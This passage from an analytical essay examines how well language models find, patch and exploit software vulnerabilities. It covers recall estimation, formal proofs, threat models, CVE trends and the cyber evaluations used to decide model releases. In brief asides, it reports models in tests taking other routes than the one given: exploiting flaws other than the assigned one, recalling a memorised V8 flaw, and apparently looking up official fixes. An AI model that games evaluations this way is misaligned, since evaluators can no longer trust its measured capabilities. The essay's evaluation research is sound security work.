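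Stable results don't show that a search is complete either. Opus 4.6 Medium matched the same 25 of the 44 reference findings in every run, so it apparently missed the other 19 all five times. (Its published recall of 68% is higher, probably because it averages the scores of the ten applications.) Repeat runs can show how much a single run misses by chance, but not what the model always misses.

The reference list also favours Snyk's product, which scored 100% only because its own findings were the standard, as Tal and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend combining models with a scanner of this kind. This advice suits the company, but the SQL injection that the scanner missed is evidence for using both. Snyk (2026) says it is using such results to improve its scanner. The test contained no memory-safety bugs or business-logic flaws, and newer models might do better.

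### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later making a second catch. If 60% of the second catch have marks, then about 60% of all the frogs probably do. Category Labs describes this method, called capture-recapture, as an analogy for estimating the number of bugs. Software engineers have used it for code inspections, in which two reviewers read the same code independently and then compare the bugs they found.

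In an invented example, one search finds 60 bugs and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The first search found 30 of the second's 50 bugs, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the bugs, and that came to 60, the program had 100. In general,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bugs that each search found, m is the number in common and N is the estimated total. The two searches found 80 different bugs between them (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain. Chance alone makes this uncertain, and a 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 85 to 115.

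The error is much larger when both searches miss the same kinds of bug. Suppose the program also has 100 bugs that neither search can find, perhaps because they break permission rules that only the developers know. The searches still find 60 and 50 bugs with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 100. The true total is 200, so 120 bugs remain to be found instead of the estimated 20.

The estimate is too low even when both searches can find every bug, if the same bugs are hard for both. Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs, of which each search finds 60%, and 100 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each search then finds 70 bugs, and the two have about 37 in common (36 easy and 1 hard). The formula gives a total of 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132 bugs. Together the searches find about 103, so about 29 seem to remain, when the real number is 97.

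Similar models are likely to miss the same bugs. Even Codex and Claude Code, which come from different companies, both missed a Linux memory leak in the test by Li, Jiang and colleagues. Newer models can reveal some of these shared misses. In Anthropic's logic-bug test, they found more of the same 21 bugs than older models did.

Two searches that work differently, such as a model and a fuzzer, should miss fewer of the same bugs, but the estimate can still go wrong. Google's BigSleep and Fuzzilli found 45 and 37 vulnerabilities in V8, with an overlap of 25%. If that is a share of all the distinct bugs they found, both found about 16, which gives an estimated total of about 100 and leaves about 35 unfound. If the overlap were roughly 60%, as Google's separate experiments suggested was possible, the same counts would give a total of about 54 and leave about 3 unfound.

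Developers fixed bugs as each tool found them, so the other tool could no longer find them. This may have reduced the overlap, which would make the estimate too high. Running both tools on the same unchanged version of the software would avoid this. Fuzzers and models may also both miss flaws that cause no crash, which would make the estimate too low.

The method requires knowing which search found each bug, and published records rarely include this. Anthropic's ledger, for example, marks duplicates but doesn't show which search found them. An estimate for one class also requires enough bugs in that class that both searches found. If one search finds three race conditions and the other finds two different ones, m is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

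### Proofs that cover every input

A fuzzer can't try every input, since there are about 18 quintillion possible inputs of just eight bytes, but a proof can show that no flaw of a certain kind remains, within stated limits. The work on 123 libraries that Anthropic and its partner Theorem published in October 2026 started from the tests that OSS-Fuzz runs on those libraries.

Claude instead proved that no input under 64 MB would make the program crash, access memory incorrectly or fail one of its own checks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests and took a few weeks. They apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

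OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. That is far more than anyone could read, but nobody needs to read it because a program called Rocq checks every step.

The work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. According to OpenNET, the bugs also included logic errors.

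These proofs could show how many flaws there were to find, which ordinary searches can't. Once a proof is complete, the program has no more flaws that break the proved property, so the ones people fixed along the way make up the full list. Researchers could give a model the old code, ask for an ordinary review and count how many of those flaws it finds. This would measure the model's recall, but only for flaws that the property rules out, which are mostly memory errors and other crashes.

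Such a test might still overstate recall, because code that is easy to prove correct may also be easy to review. Anthropic could not prove the property for some targets and is publishing their specifications. For targets that needed no code changes, it is also publishing the proofs so that outsiders can check them.

### Bugs that models missed in Monad

Category Labs' work on the Monad blockchain provides a small direct comparison between reviews and proofs. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them. When they accept a transaction, they can check only the sender's balance from three blocks earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. The design therefore reserves 10 units of Monad's currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions. Category Labs set out to prove that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee, because a single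 failure could halt the chain.

The table lists four bugs in this design and its code, and one in a later feature for storing data. The last column shows whether Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, found each bug in June 2026 without a formal specification.

| Bug | What exposed it | Found by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The design protected only the sender's reserve, though a transaction can also drain other accounts | Proof about the design | No |
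| The design let some accounts empty themselves too soon after a change in their status | Manual review, and later the proof | Yes |
| A change to the size of the reserve could take effect at the wrong time | Proof about a proposed design | Yes |
| The code did not record a balance it relied on, which mattered only in some concurrent orderings | Crash of one computer on a test network | No, in repeated trials |
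| The code read past the end of one array into the next | Proof about the code | No |

The model missed bugs in the design, in concurrent code and in memory handling. Finding two of the five bugs is not an estimate of recall, because Category Labs chose these cases to illustrate what proofs can add and says its sample is too small for firm conclusions. The model also found a bug in a function that nobody had proved correct.

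The array bug is a memory-safety error that a reviewer can easily mistake for correct code, because the two arrays are next to each other in memory and the code seems to read the right data. But the C++ standard forbids accessing one array through the other, and compilers may assume that code never does this. In a small demonstration by Category Labs, a program overwrote a value with 0 and then returned the old value, 123. Opus 4.8 missed the bug in Monad even though it was prompted to look for this general kind of error.

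A formal specification sometimes helped models find bugs even without a finished proof. When Category Labs gave Opus 4.8 a specification of the faulty concurrent code, the model first argued mistakenly that the code was correct, then found the bug when asked to look for a counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the reserve-size bug in an ordinary review but found it when attempting a proof. Anthropic's logic-bug test gave a similar result.

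Category Labs now asks models for counterexamples before asking for proofs. It has seen agents spend days trying to prove a false statement and then find a counterexample immediately when asked for one.

### What lies outside a proof

A verified program can still crash in a part that nobody has proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The author removed the proofs and documentation because Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified, then had Claude test the library with fuzzers and sanitizers.

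After about 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found a crash in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code reads the size of the contents from the archive and requests that much memory without checking whether the size is plausible. A 156-byte archive can list a size of several exabytes, which makes the program run out of memory.

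Claude also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. When a program requested memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. For an enormous request, the sum exceeded the largest 64-bit integer and wrapped around to about 23, leaving the program with far too little memory for the data. The proofs about lean-zip had assumed the runtime was correct.

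One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem doesn't cover a malicious file that the library's own compressor could never have produced. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it.

Anthropic's 239 proofs don't cover races between threads, faults in real hardware, or libraries that a program loads while it runs. They also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, while most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. The same source code can behave differently on another processor, particularly if it contains an error like the one in Monad's arrays. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers the complete behaviour of one x86 program on Linux. Zellic, a security company, believes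 this is the first published proof of its kind.

Mistakes in the specification are harder to notice, especially if a model wrote it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, describe a benchmark in which models wrote specifications of real systems. Almost all the specifications had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% for matching the code. When the researchers asked Claude for a specification of how etcd keeps its servers in agreement, it essentially reproduced one from the appendix of a well-known paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

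Running the formal description and the real program on the same inputs can catch some mismatches. OpenNET reports such a comparison for another part of Anthropic's project, a verified interpreter for a subset of Python. This interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

A valid proof can also be useless if its assumptions exclude every case that matters. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). It restricted x to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof that a server never shows one user another's files would be just as useless if it assumed that the server had only one user.

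## What uneven coverage means for threat models

How much a missed flaw matters depends on who else might find it. Security teams describe the possible attackers, their resources and their goals in a threat model. A small web shop might plan for criminals who try published exploits on thousands of sites at once. A phone maker also has to plan for governments that can pay a team to study one product for a year.

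Attackers can use language models too, so a threat model needs to estimate, for each class of flaw, how likely the defender is to have found a given flaw and how likely an attacker is to find one the defender missed. A language model that is good at finding memory errors but bad at finding mistakes in permission rules changes both estimates, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### One flaw against all of them

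A defender wants to find every serious flaw, but an attacker needs only one that works. In a hypothetical example, a model finds a particular flaw in 5% of its runs, and the runs are independent. A defender who scans the code once has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, while an attacker who scans it 100 times has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

The gap is wider when a program has many flaws. Suppose it has 20 like this one, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another. An attacker needs three runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A defender needs 117 runs for a 95% chance of finding all 20.

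Defenders have advantages that this arithmetic leaves out. They can search the software before they release it, and they know which rules it should follow. They can also afford the runs. At the average price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, under $20 a run, 117 runs would cost less than $2,400. The attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working exploit before somebody fixes it.

A 5% chance of finding a flaw in one run becomes a 99.4% chance over 100 runs only if the runs are independent. The 5% might be an average over 20 search set-ups, one of which always finds the flaw while the other 19 never do. Someone who picks one of these at random and runs it 100 times still has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. Defenders in this position would gain more from varying the model, prompt and harness than from repeating the same scan.

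When a defender's set-up misses a flaw, an attacker with the same set-up misses it too, which gives the defender some protection. There is no such protection against an attacker who uses a different model or a person who knows the product well.

### More finds, and more attacks

Some expect defenders to benefit more than attackers. If both sides use similar models, they will mostly find the same easy flaws, and attackers can no longer use those flaws once developers fix them. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) called the surge in discoveries "a new world", and a reader replied that the bugs had probably been there all along and that people were now closing them faster than ever.

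Epoch AI, a research group, counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The June 2026 total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise, but that more people may also have been looking for vulnerabilities.

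The number of CVEs across all software has doubled. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the tracking site CVE.ICU's count of 97,664 for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In late September, experts were still projecting about 96,000 for the full year.

These counts show that people are finding more flaws, but not that fewer remain. Evidence of a decline would require repeating the same search on the same software every month and seeing the number of new finds fall. Developers also keep adding code. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that code written by models is about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code written by people, so faster programming probably means more new flaws.

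According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck estimates that attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, or 1,363 so far in 2026, and says this share has been stable. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that in the first half of the year, attackers were as likely to exploit flaws found by AI as other flaws. In July, The Next Web concluded that exploitation had not risen with discovery.

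But if the total doubles and the same share is exploited, twice as many flaws are exploited. Google's count of exploited flaws also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). VulnCheck's total is about ten times higher, so the two evidently count different things. The average new flaw may therefore be no more dangerous than before, but an organisation that runs a lot of software has a greater number of dangerous flaws to deal with.

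The security company Securin argues that AI-found flaws carry above-average risk. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, found that attackers had exploited four of 185 CVEs publicly credited to AI (2.2%), compared with 0.5% of all 2026 CVEs in the same catalogue. With only four cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5.4%. People may also be more likely to announce AI's role when the flaw is in important software, which attackers prefer to target. VulnCheck found only two exploited flaws among the 442 it attributes to Anthropic.

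### Attacks that start from the fix

A second expectation is that attackers will gain while fixes lag behind discoveries. Google's figures, reported by Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, give this some support. The average number of newly exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, rose from 8 to 11, so other exploited flaws rose from about 2.5 to 7 and account for most of the increase.

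Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have a model compare a patch with the old code than to search for a new flaw. In Pu and colleagues' kernel test, agents given the developers' fixes did far better on out-of-bounds errors than on races, so a patch for an out-of-bounds error probably helps attackers more than a patch for a race. Classes of flaw that models find easily without a patch may also be easy for them to exploit with one.

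A defender's discovery can start this process. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, CVE-2026-1731, which an autonomous agent from Hacktron AI had found. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of publication and five more groups within seven days.

It is harder to say how fast attacks have become in general. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. If the second figure covers only flaws published in that half-year, it leaves out any that were exploited later, which would explain some of the drop. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites the security company Mandiant's finding that the mean time of exploitation was seven days before the patch was released. Both figures can be true, because a few attacks long before a patch can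 pull the mean below zero while leaving the median high.

Fixing flaws faster can limit attacks that come after a patch is released, but it can't prevent those that come before. A June 2026 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws. According to Cornelißen, the deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check for a break-in.

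None of CISA's criteria concerns the class of flaw. That makes sense for flaws that are already public, because nobody still has to find them. Which classes models find reliably matters more when deciding how much to worry about unreported flaws.

### The PHP emergency

The October 2026 emergency in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, supports parts of both expectations. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but could not exploit them, so developers left them unfixed. In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with help from AI. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes two critical flaws that let attackers run their own code on a server.

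The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before publishing them on 21 October. The effort stayed mostly secret, and the mass attacks Whittaker had expected did not come at first, but many servers still lacked the fixes. Two weeks later, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a chained exploit was seriously damaging servers.

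According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI held that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But Amazon detected some exploitation before the public release. Whittaker thinks those attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. If they found them independently, defenders did not have the head start OpenAI described.

In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of an immediate disaster is weak evidence that it had, because the early fixes may have prevented one.

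The case also shows that a bug judged unexploitable can later become exploitable. People had found these bugs by 2024, so better recall would not have helped. The mistake was to assume that nobody would ever be able to exploit them. A team with a list of such bugs now has good reason to recheck it with a current model.

### When the fix is faulty

Defenders gain from a discovery only if the fix works. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password reports on 6,480 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six vulnerabilities. The researchers varied the instructions and left out 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix. The table combines 1Password's results with figures from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

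| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open | 49.4% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

Even in the first two rows, more than a third of the patches were fragile. Spring AI, a toolkit for Java programs, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. The proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one, but many patches only neutralised certain characters. An attacker might get around such a patch with different characters.

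These rates, from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, don't apply to ordinary flaws, because Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet deliberately chose flaws whose official fixes were complicated. They chose only six, so the sample is small despite the thousands of patches. The same two models that wrote the patches also did much of the grading.

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a critical review by Trail of Bits. Some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and the models ran at their default effort. The review found that 86% of the patches it examined blocked the exploit supplied with the task, though it warns that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, objects that there is no human rate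 to compare with the 26%. In the two projects where the paper makes it possible to check, the first fix by human developers was also defective.

1Password's own breakdown partly answers this criticism. The models produced clean fixes 31% of the time with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, so misleading prompts explain only some of the failures. The breakdown doesn't show what higher effort or better testing would have achieved. Neither side is neutral, since the paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI.

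Wheeler also cites PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 repair tasks in C and C++, which is better evidence because it covers many more flaws. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

Memory errors lose some of their advantage when it comes to patching, because a sanitizer can confirm that such a flaw exists but is unreliable for checking the repair. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that a patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug, and that benchmarks often don't detect the difference. An incomplete patch can leave users worse off than no patch, because it shows attackers where to look while the flaw is still exploitable.

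### Do attackers move to other classes?

A third expectation is that risk will move to the classes that scans miss. Verma's comparison seems to support this at first. The table shows the shares of two broad classes among CVEs credited to AI, CVEs with a public exploit, and all CVEs published in 2026 up to late July.

| Class | Credited to AI | With a public exploit | All 2026 CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
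| Memory corruption | 50.1% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| Injection | 4.2% | 31.0% | 23.0% |

(Another passage in the same article gives somewhat different figures, such as 57.7% for memory corruption among the AI finds, but the pattern is the same.)

In the tests on Python and JavaScript, injection was one of the classes that models found best. The flaws attackers use most are probably scarce in the models' findings because the searches concentrated on C and C++ programs, as with Anthropic's dashboard. If so, the neglected risk is in software that nobody has scanned, and defenders can reduce it by using the same models to scan more web applications.

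Models often missed flaws in permission rules specific to one program, however, even in code they had been told to examine. Memory-safe languages will make this weakness more visible. In another invented example, a program has 70 memory errors and 30 other flaws, and a model finds 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, for an overall recall of 68%. Developers then rewrite the program in a language that rules out the memory errors, leaving the other 30 flaws. The model's recall falls to 40%, although the model is no worse and the program is safer, with 18 missed flaws instead of 32.

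There is little direct evidence that attackers have changed their targets in response to AI scanning. Attackers already used injection and login flaws heavily before it, so the high share of these flaws among those exploited now doesn't show a change. To show one, researchers would need to break down exploited flaws in the same way over several years, separating software that defenders have scanned with models from software they haven't.

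### What a clean scan is evidence of

A scan that finds nothing should lower a team's estimate of the risk by an amount that depends on recall. If the chance that a program contains a flaw of some class is p, and the scan would find such a flaw with probability r, then after a clean scan the chance is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If the chance of a flaw before the scan (p) is 50% and the model finds 90% of such flaws (r), a clean scan lowers that chance to 9%. If r is 20%, the chance falls only to 44%. A team could reasonably treat a clean report as good evidence against buffer overflows but almost no evidence against errors in file-access permissions. Nobody has measured r for timing leaks, so there is no sound value to use in the formula.

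The value of r also depends on the harness. If the harness accepts only bugs that trigger a sanitizer, recall for most logic flaws is close to zero, however good the model is. A useful scan report would therefore list the classes the search could have confirmed as well as those it found.

Lists of what AI misses also go out of date quickly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that criminals had prepared a mass attack using a zero-day that Google believed an AI model had very probably helped them find. The zero-day was a logic flaw in which a developer had hard-coded a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Google discovered the plan and told the vendor, which fixed the flaw. The Next Web credits Google's discovery with preventing the attack.

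This single success is compatible with the low scores on access control, since nobody knows how many attempts failed. But an attacker doesn't need a high average score. A threat model that left out logic flaws because language models were bad at finding them would have missed this attack. Models are also getting better at finding logic bugs quickly, as Anthropic's tests showed.

An entry in a threat model such as "models rarely find race conditions" needs a date, a model and a harness next to it. It also needs to be reviewed while the software is still in use, because attackers will be able to search today's software with next year's models. This matters most for devices that never receive updates, because their owners can't fix a flaw when a better model finds it. For these devices, the defender's estimate of what attackers can find has to cover every model that will appear while the device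 is in use.

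## Which evaluations should decide a model's release

Before releasing a language model, a company has to make a similar forecast of what attackers could do with it, including attackers with more time and better tools than the company's own testers. A release gate is an evaluation whose result decides whether the company releases the model, to whom, or with what safeguards. If models are much better at finding some classes of flaw than others, a gate that covers only a few classes can lead to the wrong decision.

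### What the thresholds require

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and that was enough for the company to delay parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

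Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single critical level for cyber. A model reaches it if the help it gives attackers with high-impact attacks adds expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model is approaching that level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

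Google can still release a model at the critical level if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider how widely it plans to release the model and whether other companies already offer an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among the AI companies in the forum, says companies must also weigh the benefits to defenders, who use many of the same abilities.

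Neither company's definition mentions classes of vulnerability, but OpenAI's first condition favours some classes in practice. Browsers and operating systems are typical well-protected critical systems, and most of their code is in C and C++. A model that found and exploited only memory errors could therefore meet the condition, while one that found only broken permission rules in web applications probably would not, even if it let attackers steal large numbers of customers' records.

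### The decision on Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name any score that led to the decision.

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview mainly on previously unknown flaws in real software. They explain that its scores on older benchmarks were mostly close to the maximum, and that tests on known flaws make it hard to tell skill from memory.

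One of their internal tests still separated the models. Each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). Claude Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic was less concerned about the model finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. In April, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure that ability. By late May there were two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic had updated a third, SCONE-bench.

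| Test | What the score counts | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Flaws in V8, out of 41, that the model used to run code of its choice | 21 | 0 for every other model in the same harness |
| ExploitGym | Flaws, out of 898, that the model used to run unauthorised code | 157 | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| ExploitGym, any route | As above, but including break-ins through a different flaw | 226 | 36 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
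| SCONE-bench | Simulated thefts from 12 smart contracts | $35 million | about $20 million for the next-best model |

Every model in ExploitBench could at least reach or trigger the flaws, so a test of only those steps would have shown little difference between Mythos Preview and models that could not complete a single exploit. The models differed most in exploit development, which is a good reason to give it a lot of weight.

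In 69 of its 226 successes on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw from the one it had been given. The main score leaves these out because it measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. A company deciding whether to release a model should probably include them, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

### A clear jump in exploitation, an unclear one in discovery

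Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Anthropic's account with the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

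Models had already saturated every benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that Epoch AI knew of. Large organisations had published a surge of serious vulnerabilities, but this could not establish whether newer models were better at finding them. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

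Epoch AI cites AISLE's claim that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a published flaw is probably easier than finding it, so this is fairly weak evidence. Curl is a harder test because its developers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and made four false reports.

Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in exploit development. Its advantage in discovery probably came more from making fewer false reports and judging severity better. But ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the tests that contributed most to the jump in the index, consist mostly of memory errors, so the index can't show whether exploitation improved as much for other classes.

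### Which classes the tests cover

By September, OpenAI also had to replace tests that had become too easy. It retired two of them, including CVE-Bench, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Epoch AI describes CVE-Bench as a set of 40 vulnerable web applications. None of the six automated tests OpenAI used on Astra is a set of web applications, so choosing harder tests also changed which classes of flaw its tests cover.

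OpenAI also had Irregular, a security company, test Astra. The UK government does its own testing through the AI Security Institute, which published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table shows what a model must do in the main tests and what information about vulnerability classes is in their published descriptions.

| Test | Results from | The model's task | Classes of flaw |
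|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Anthropic, OpenAI | Exploit known flaws in V8 | No breakdown, but the higher scores require control of memory |
| ExploitGym | Anthropic, OpenAI | Exploit known flaws in C and C++ programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Breakdown by software, not by class |
| OSS-Fuzz | Anthropic | Find flaws in open-source programs and cause the worst possible crash | Only flaws that cause a crash |
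| Firefox 147 | Anthropic | Exploit flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine | Not stated |
| SCONE-bench | Cheng and colleagues | Find and exploit flaws in smart contracts | Not stated |
| SEC-bench Pro | OpenAI | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines | Not stated |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Find and exploit flaws in 22 targets, nearly all previously unknown | Withheld while developers fix the flaws |
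| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | Not stated |
| Capture the flag | AI Security Institute | Break into a system and retrieve a hidden text | Not stated |
| The Last Ones | AI Security Institute | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Not stated |

None of these sources gives a separate score for logic flaws, races, timing leaks or design errors. Some of the tests surely include such flaws. For example, Irregular reports that Astra found a flaw that let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in, which could well be a missing permission check. But outsiders can't tell from the totals how well the models do on each class.

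Cheng and colleagues themselves call for tests that cover more classes of vulnerability.

### The case for a score for each class

In an invented example, a test has 100 tasks. A company runs it on an old model and a new one.

| Class | Tasks | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 80 | 68 | 68 |
| Logic flaws | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **74** | **81** |

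The total rises by only seven points, to 81, while the share of logic flaws that the model finds rises from 10% to 80%. The total would also be 81 if the new model had solved seven more memory tasks and no more logic tasks.

The company would need to respond differently if a model became much better at finding memory errors than if it became much better at finding logic flaws. Developers have sanitizers, fuzzers and memory-safe languages to use against memory errors, but few general tools against logic flaws. The company would also need to warn different organisations. Most of Anthropic's first partners were large technology companies, but a jump in the ability to find logic flaws would also threaten small companies' web applications.

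Class scores can also reveal progress that gates based on exploit development would miss. Exploiting a memory error in a modern browser takes a lot of work, but many logic flaws take almost no work to exploit once found. In Bouchari and colleagues' exercise with the shop receipts, for example, finding the flaw was most of the attack. A model could become much better at finding such flaws without improving on ExploitBench.

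Comparing a new model's overall capability with that of models already on the market may also understate what the new model adds, because two models can be equally capable overall while one is far better at finding a particular class of vulnerability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already generally available. Google's framework also allows such comparisons.

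### Objections to class scores

An attacker doesn't need to be good at every class of vulnerability. Harm comes from a complete attack, which may combine several flaws with stolen passwords and configuration mistakes. A test of whole attacks therefore measures the danger more directly than a list of scores for each class.

That is a good argument against using class scores alone. But a simulated network contains only the flaws its builders put there. If none of the 32 steps in The Last Ones involves a race condition, a model could become excellent at race conditions without changing its score on that exercise. Class scores can reveal such an improvement before anyone builds an exercise that includes a race condition.

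There are also few tasks for testing rare classes. A model that solves none of 10 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 28% (the upper end of the 95% interval). Lowering that limit below 5% would take 73 tasks without a success, and it may be hard to find that many good tasks for timing leaks or design errors.

A small set of tasks can still show a large change. In the invented example, the new model solved seven logic tasks that the old one had failed and failed none that the old one had solved. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. A rise from 1 to 4 would be much less convincing, because chance would produce such a split about a quarter of the time. Companies could publish the number of tasks next to each score so that readers don't put too much trust in small differences.

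Reporting results by vulnerability class would take little effort for the larger tests, though developers may have to keep some class labels secret until the flaws are fixed. ExploitGym has more than 800 tasks, and OpenAI already breaks down Sandbox Bench results by kind of software, which takes about the same effort. Astra succeeded on four of five runtimes, five of fourteen file parsers and one of three network proxies.

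The last objection is that tests leak into training data or become too easy, and that this will happen sooner to a small set of tasks for one class than to a large mixed set. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks memorization may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw in V8 that it recalled.

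OpenAI responded by collecting 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Companies could refresh the tasks for other classes in the same way, although finding enough new flaws would take longer for rare classes. Combining classes into one total score doesn't solve the problem either. SiliconANGLE reports scores between 83.6% and 86.2% for three recent models on CyberGym, which consists almost entirely of memory errors. Adding a few logic tasks to a test like that would barely change the total, even if models still missed many logic flaws.

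### What a low score would justify

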